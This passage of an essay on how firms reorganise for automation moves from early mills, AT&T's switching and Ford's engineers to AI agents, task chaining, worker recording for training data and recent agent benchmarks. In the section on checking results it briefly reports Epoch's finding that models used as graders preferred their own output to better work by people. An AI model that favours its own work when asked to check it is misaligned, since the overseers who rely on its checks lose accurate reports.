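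Juhász and colleagues explain why some mills performed badly with a model in which a plant has to do several things well at once. In a simplified version, a mill's output depends on how well it handles layout, power supply and supervision, multiplied together. A mill that gets each of them 80 per cent right produces 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent of what it could, while one that gets each half right produces only 12.5 per cent. Small differences in know-how can therefore leave some mills far behind.

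The buildings support this explanation. In the early years, owners seem to have chosen the number of floors and the shape of the floor plan almost at random, while later mills looked much more alike. In the early period, mills that opened later were also more productive, even after the researchers allowed for their newer machines. If owners had mainly been learning how to run the machines, the older mills should have been more productive.

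Mills near a highly productive mill also tended to do better, as we would expect if owners copied their neighbours. This pattern had disappeared by the 1840s, and it never appeared in the other two industries. The researchers also checked whether Napoleon's blockade of British trade, better locations or differences in plant size could explain the results, and concluded that they could not.

Still, comparing three industries cannot rule out other differences between them as the cause, and the researchers describe the link between the bad mills and the need to reorganise as suggestive. If they are right, this is strong evidence against the idea that reorganisation has to come first, because owners bought the machines, put them in badly planned buildings and learned afterwards, often by going bankrupt. As with electric motors a century later, a firm could install the machine first but had to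 reorganise to get the full benefit.

### Why AT&T kept its operators

The American telephone company AT&T had the opposite problem, because it was already very well organised around the telephone operators it would have to replace, who once made up more than half of its workforce. Inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s, as Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) recount in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Replacing the operators then took decades.

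A telephone operator's main task was about as simple and standard as any in this history. When a lamp lit up on her switchboard, she plugged in a cord, asked for the number, plugged the other end of the cord into the right line and rang it. Telephone companies taught operators set phrases and timed how quickly they answered. If dividing and codifying a task were enough to make it easy to automate, AT&T should have been among the first companies to automate.

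An independent company opened an automatic telephone exchange in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. Feigenbaum and Gross find that the technology was a smaller obstacle for AT&T than the fact that call switching affected nearly everything else the company did. AT&T started to automate only after it had adapted the new technology and its own organisation to each other.

Following a call through an automatic exchange shows why. The caller has to dial, so he needs a new telephone, a directory that gives every number in a form he can dial, and instructions for dialing. Operators had also noted the charges for long-distance calls and helped people who did not know whom to ask for. The company had to find another way to do each of these jobs or keep some operators for them. Customers, rather than machines, took over part of the switching work.

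Market size also mattered. Automatic switching spread as the equipment improved and towns grew, but at first it was profitable only in larger places, partly because operators became less efficient as a city grew. In a small town, one operator could reach every line from her chair. A big city had several exchanges, and a call from one to another usually needed a second operator. If a city had ten exchanges of equal size and people called each other at random, nine calls in ten would need two operators.

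Once AT&T started, it moved quickly for the size of its network. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* reports that mechanical switching replaced operators in over half of the American telephone network between 1920 and 1940. The company converted city after city, which suggests that much of the earlier delay came from working out how to do it the first time.

Of the three studies, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that reorganisation has to come first. But the reorganisation differed from Taylor's or Ford's. The operator's job was already narrow, closely supervised and full of rules. AT&T had to change the work around it, including what customers had to do. The study also supports the scale explanation, since even a company that had solved these problems had no reason to automate a small exchange until the equipment got cheaper or the town got bigger.

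## What AI needs from an organisation before it takes over a task

AT&T's history is complicated, but managers who want a lesson for AI usually hear a simpler one, that preparation comes first. On this view, a firm must document how it does a job, divide the job into clear steps, and standardise the cases before it can hand the steps to a machine. The best precedent is the transfer machine, with its fixed design and known order of cuts.

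One objection is that the transfer machine needed all this because it could not adjust. Most of the AI that firms now adopt is built on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and other data and respond to instructions in ordinary language. An AI agent is a model that can also act, for example by opening files or sending messages, and nobody has to build a new one for each job.

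Suppose a manufacturer wants to automate its answers to suppliers who ask why they have not been paid. With 1990s software, suppliers would have had to type the invoice number into a form, and somebody would have had to write a rule for every possible cause of delay. An AI agent can read an email in any wording, look up the invoice and draft an answer. It may need only a paragraph of instructions and three good past replies as examples. If the supplier forgets the invoice number, the agent can search by date and amount.

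The agent still needs permission to open the payment records. Somebody has to be able to tell whether its answer is right, and somebody needs the authority to promise a payment date. So the reply is convincing about the form and the rules, but it does not cover everything the firm has to provide.

### Why a step's neighbours matter

Whether a firm should give a step to AI can depend on the steps around it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a series of steps in a fixed order. A worker can do a step by hand, or give it to AI and check each attempt until one is right. The worker can also give AI several steps in a row and check only the last one. The paper calls this a chain, and counts a step as automated only if it comes before the last step in a chain, so that nobody checks its output.

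The worker's expected time on a chain is the time for one check, including writing the request, divided by the chance that the AI gets every step right. The table below uses numbers from the article, but the job (a monthly sales report) and the minutes are only illustrative.

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check | Chance that AI gets it right | Expected checking time if AI does this step alone |
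|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the sales figures | 25 min | 25 min | 95% | 26.3 min |
| Decide which figures to trust | 6 min | 3.5 min | 30% | 11.7 min |
| Draft the report | 8 min | 4 min | 90% | 4.4 min |

If the firm takes the steps one at a time, the worker should do the first two and leave the draft to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But if AI does all three and the worker checks only the finished report, the expected time is

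4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes

The worker will reject about three reports before getting a good one, but each check takes only four minutes, and nobody has to spend 25 minutes collecting figures.

AI is bad at the middle step, which a person could do in about half the time AI is expected to take. AI still does the step because a person who took over in the middle would have to check or redo the earlier work. If the worker kept the first step for some other reason, the worker would do the middle step too, because chaining just the last two steps would take 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 for doing them separately.

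The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In another of the article's examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If they alternate, the quickest option is to do all four by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI can do them as a chain, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. A manager would get this saving just by rearranging the steps, much as Ford's engineers rearranged their machines, without making any step simpler or more standard.

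The weak point of the basic model is its assumption that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step, and that the worker always notices a mistake. Someone who reads a tidy sales report for four minutes may well miss that it rests on the wrong figures, and in this example the AI picks the wrong ones 70 per cent of the time. If a proper check took more than about nine minutes, the chain would no longer be faster than the 35.4-minute arrangement. Demirer and colleagues accept that longer chains may take longer to check, and argue that chaining is still worthwhile as long as the extra checking for each added step takes less time than doing that step separately.

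In their model's two-step example, improving the AI brings no gain until it is good enough to take over the easier step. Further improvements bring shrinking gains until the AI is reliable enough to chain both steps, when the gains jump again. A firm may therefore see little return for a while and then have good reason to rearrange its work quickly. Electric motors had a similar delay, though the model leaves out the old buildings and shafts that slowed their adoption. In the model, the technology improves first and the reorganisation follows.

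Over a longer period the firm can also redraw jobs, and this part of the model resembles Babbage's account of wages. A job's pay reflects every skill it needs, even when the worker is using only one of them. A university, for example, pays a professor's rate even for the minutes spent wiping the board. Giving that task to a cleaner would save on wages, but someone would have to stop the lecture to explain what to wipe. AI can reduce the skill a broad job needs, which favours keeping tasks together, but it can also make passing work between people easier, which favours splitting them. Demirer and colleagues therefore do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

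Testing the claim about neighbouring steps required data on which tasks people already give to AI and the order in which those tasks come. The data on AI use came from a 2025 study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, matched to about 18,000 tasks in the O*NET database. O*NET does not list tasks in order, so another language model sorted them. The test also used 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had written down in sequence.

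In both datasets, the tasks that people gave to AI were next to each other more often than chance would produce. In comparisons within the same group of occupations or type of activity, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to go to AI if the task just before or after it did. That is a sizeable difference, because people used AI for only about 13 per cent of the O*NET tasks. Whether a task two places away went to AI made no clear difference. In the business processes, firms also gave AI fewer steps when the suitable ones were scattered, but there was no clear effect of this kind in the O*NET occupations.

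AI may be good at neighbouring tasks simply because they resemble each other, and Demirer and colleagues do not claim to have found a causal effect. The conversation records do not show whether anyone checked the work between steps. Runs of AI tasks in O*NET averaged 1.45 tasks, so most "chains" were single tasks. The data also predate the longer-running agents of 2026, which the model may fit better.

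### Instruction files and redesigned workflows

Software firms have started writing procedures for agents. Programmers keep instructions for agents in a file beside their code, often called AGENTS.md. The file covers how to build and test the program and which conventions to follow. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced "skills", folders of instructions that its models open when a task requires them.

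These files resemble Taylor's instruction cards, but they usually leave much more open. A card for a lathe gave every cut, speed and feed, whereas an instruction file may list only the tests the program has to pass and the folders the agent must not touch. Nobody has to time a worker to write one, and a programmer can add a line whenever the agent makes a mistake. Programmers write much of this documentation after the agent has started work.

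In MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation*, the management researchers Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan give more ambitious advice. They recommend that firms redesign whole workflows around what agents can do, but choose only a few because each takes a substantial investment. If they are right about the investment, preparation is still a serious obstacle, even with models that accept loose instructions.

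We have little good evidence yet on whether redesign raises the return on AI. The most relevant test is a 2026 experiment by Kim and colleagues with start-ups that had the same AI tools and training, and differed only in what their founders learned about reorganising production around AI. Demirer and colleagues cite the result as support for the older finding that information technology pays off mainly when firms change how they work. The American aid programme in Italy allowed a similar comparison, but this one has the advantage that the researchers planned it. However, a start-up has few old routines to undo, so the result may not apply to a large company.

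*From Horizontal Layering to Vertical Integration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that firms should reverse the division of labour. Software companies commonly have separate groups for the part of a program that users see, the part behind it, testing and operations. With N groups, there are N(N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that may have to coordinate, so five groups make ten pairs. The paper proposes that one engineer with AI take a feature from first request to finished product, which leaves no pairs to coordinate. Mutual Benefit Life had done something similar when it gave each insurance application to a single case manager.

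The researchers report that this way of working used 8 to 33 times fewer resources. That figure comes from comparing an established company with a start-up built around AI, and the two would have differed in many ways even without AI. Several of the researchers also work for an AI company. The case is more useful as an example of what some firms are trying than as a measure of the gain.

Scientists seem to be reorganising in a different direction. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) studied 117,211 articles in the journal PLOS ONE, which publishes a statement of what each author did. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, fewer people took part in each activity than the earlier trend would suggest, and each researcher did a narrower range of activities. These changes occurred mostly in teams whose members had never worked together before, and were much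 smaller in established teams.

AI came first, and new teams apparently formed around it without anyone telling these scientists to divide their work more finely so that they could use it. Bianchini and Coroama date the change by the release of ChatGPT and do not observe which teams used it, so something else that changed after 2022 could be part of the cause. Still, the old teams' inertia is what we would expect if existing arrangements get in the way of a new tool.

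### Keystrokes and head cameras

Some companies are collecting recordings of people at work instead of written procedures. In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that new software would record their mouse movements and keystrokes (Roytburg, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, 2026). The software also took occasional pictures of their screens. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, predicted in a memo that agents would "primarily do the work" and that people would guide them and check the results (quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*).

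Meta recorded employees' activity to give its AI models examples of things that nobody writes in a manual. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes Meta as explaining that models were good at coding but still had trouble with drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts. At first employees could not opt out. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, partly because it could capture passwords and immigration documents. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes while they did something sensitive.

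Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could access the recordings, which included private conversations. Meta had paused the programme by 22 June, when Washenko (2026) reported the pause in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. In September the programme was still suspended, and Meta had not explained whether it ever trained a model on the data. Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme resumed.

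Robot developers want recordings of people working with their hands. The start-up Memories.ai recruits gig workers to film themselves doing physical jobs, and it told Shao (2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*) that its customers included three leading AI laboratories. Much of this filming is done in India. In a textile factory in Karur, Shoba Kirubakaran wore a camera while she packed aprons in plastic. It was her third time wearing one, but she learned what the footage was for only when a reporter for NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) told her.

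A head camera is in some ways a successor to the film camera that the Gilbreths used in motion study, since both can capture movements that workers could not describe. But the Gilbreths and Taylor wanted to find the best motions and make everybody use them, so they discarded the rest. Robot developers can use the variation in training. In Karur, a company called Objectways films its staff screwing lids on and off dozens of different bottles, repeating the job about 100 times. It also pays Americans to film their housework, because a robot that has learned to grip India's steel plates might crush a ceramic one.

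Detroit's engineers made every engine block alike, but Objectways leaves the bottles as they are and collects more kinds of them. Training on varied objects is also the main advance over record-playback, which repeated one machinist's performance on one part. But collecting that variety takes work, and a robot may still fail with an object unlike any in its training.

Recording also leaves workers more autonomy than time study did, at least at first. The moulders at Watertown were timed with a stopwatch to set a standard time for their work, while Meta's employees could go on doing their jobs in their own way. A spokesman said that the recordings were only for training AI and not for performance reviews, according to heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*. But a log of somebody's keystrokes could also show how long each job took, so the company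 could easily use it for time study if it changed its mind. In the longer run, workers may have more to fear from a machine that learns their whole job than from a faster pace.

The moulders at least knew when someone was timing them. Workers at a garment factory on the edge of Delhi suspected that their cameras had to do with AI. The Wire reported that a young tailor named Ankush Yadav and his friends prised the cameras open, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands and voices.

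Some companies ask workers for consent before using footage of them to train robots. Sushmitha, a tailor with a shop in a Bengaluru market, knew that a robot trained on her footage might one day do her job. She agreed because the company paid her, according to Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026). But she could agree only for herself, and a robot that learned to sew from her would also compete with other tailors.

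Pay for video can look generous next to local wages. A housewife in Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) earned just over $2 per hour of video. Kirubakaran makes $90 a month for factory work, at about nine hours a day, six days a week, or roughly 40 cents an hour. An hour of video can therefore earn about five times as much as an hour of factory work, which makes it harder to justify filming people without their consent.

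Unions could bargain over recordings, as some did over time study, but they would have to settle different questions, such as who may use the recordings and whether workers get a share of the income from them.

The writer Cory Doctorow (2026) argues in *Taylorism and AI's shared sales-pitch* that Taylor used time study to sell owners a feeling of control over workforces too large to watch, and that AI companies now sell the same feeling to those owners' successors. He overstates when he writes that Taylor's methods left businesses worse off wherever they were used, since output rose sharply at Midvale and in Renault's first trials. His account of what attracts some managers is better supported, because General Electric's engineers said much the same about numerical control. But a wish for control can explain only why a manager buys an AI system, which may still fail to do the job.

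### Ford's written rules

Ford's recent experience with AI is a good test of the advice to document the work first. Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said in June 2026 that the company had "mistakenly" thought AI would produce a high-quality product once it was given the design requirements (quoted by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*).

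Ford had documents, but Yu argues that they left out much of what its engineers knew, such as where to look when a part showed the first signs of trouble. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* reports that many of those engineers left before Ford had preserved their knowledge. Over three years the company brought in 350 veterans. Rogelberg's *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (2026) describes how they hold compulsory weekly design reviews, train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools. Poon told reporters that AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it".

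Ford said that the 350 came "through internal promotions or new talent", and that in 2023 it had already put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one leader. Several headlines presented this more dramatically, as a story of AI failing and people returning, but Ford kept using AI. In 33 plants, smartphones mounted on the line check hoses and electrical connections and alert the operator when one is wrong. They do a narrow job with a known right answer, much like the probes that checked for broken drills on a transfer machine. Yu points out that such a camera can only compare a part with the standard, and will approve a badly designed part.

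In 2026 Ford came first among mainstream brands in JD Power's survey of new cars, up from tenth the year before. But by Yu's count it issued 153 recalls in 2025, about twice General Motors' 2014 record of 77. Many recalls concern cars that engineers designed years earlier, so they are poor evidence for or against the AI tools. The veterans, the cameras and the merged departments also arrived at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

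The Ford case shows that a firm can have written rules and still lack the knowledge that AI needs. Ford got that knowledge from people, without dividing the engineers' work into smaller steps or making them all follow one method.

### From 2.5 per cent to 41.3 per cent

The best evidence that preparation is becoming less important comes from tests on whole projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real freelance jobs that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The improvement did not depend on clients dividing the projects into smaller pieces.

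The formula for chains gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If a client could reject bad work and ask again, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the average number of checks for one good result would have fallen from

1 ÷ 0.025 = 40

to

1 ÷ 0.413 = 2.4

In practice, an agent that fails a project once will often fail it again, so many projects would still need a person. Even so, an agent that needs only two or three checks may be cheaper than hiring someone, while hardly anyone would try one that needs 40.

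Freelance projects are easier to hand over than most work, however, because a client who hires a stranger has usually already separated the job from the rest of the business, written a brief and collected the files. The index shows that agents can now often work without a fixed method or having the task divided into small steps, but it does not show how they would manage without the brief.

At Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported the following month. The engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. The figure measures code contributions, not the engineers' whole job, which also includes deciding what to build and judging the result. Those tasks may take as much skill as writing the code.

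Software was also unusually well prepared for AI. The code and its history are in files that an agent can read, and automatic tests reveal many mistakes within minutes. Programmers developed these practices over decades so they could work together. A company whose records are on paper, or whose mistakes appear only after a year, is unlikely to reach 90 per cent as quickly.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, got a less encouraging result when it tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. Graded against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

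The models may have done worse here partly because in-house work depends on knowledge that a freelance brief supplies, but Epoch also set a different standard and chose different kinds of work. The faults it describes do not seem to come from a lack of documents either. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A manager could ask for a second draft, which might help with one of these faults, but it is harder to write an instruction that gets a model to identify which result matters.

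### Access, checks and someone to answer for the work

AI will probably still need access to information however good the models become. An agent cannot look up a payment in a database that it has no permission to open, and it cannot know why a part failed ten years ago if only a retired engineer remembers. It may be able to find what it needs in old emails and design files, or ask a person, so a firm does not always have to write a manual. But wide access is also a risk, as Meta found when its recordings became visible across the company.

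Firms will also need a way to check the results. In the model of chains, whether AI gets the work depends largely on how long the results take to check, and Anthropic's use of Claude fits this, because programmers can test code quickly. A firm cannot simply leave the checking to another copy of the model, since Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. As AI gets more reliable, firms may check a sample instead of every result, as many factories do with parts. They will still need people who can recognise a bad result, and those people may be hard to find once nobody learns the job by doing it. Ford has its veterans train younger engineers partly for this reason.

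Someone must also be accountable for the work, as the shoemaker once was for the whole shoe. Zhang and colleagues assign this responsibility to the engineer, who remains liable for code that AI has written. Customers, courts and managers impose this requirement, so a better model does not remove it. A better model could, however, let one person take responsibility for far more work than before, perhaps more than they can properly understand.

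Dividing work into small steps seems a much less certain requirement. Narrow, repeated jobs were easier to give to simple machines, but a model that can take on a whole project does not need the work divided this way. Dividing it among several people can even slow the work down, because each additional person means more stopping, checking and explaining. Smaller steps are still useful where AI can do only part of a job reliably, but even then an agent can often divide the work itself, without a manager doing so beforehand.

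Fixed methods may fall out of use for similar reasons. Taylor wanted one best way to do each job because his managers had to instruct people and predict how long they would take. A transfer machine could do a job in only one way. An AI agent can handle two late payments in different ways and get both right. Some employers will still have to insist on a set procedure, for example where a regulator requires one. Others may find it worth standardising only the result. A clerk who checks fifty replies to suppliers a day will want the invoice number, the reason for the delay and the promised date in the same place every time.
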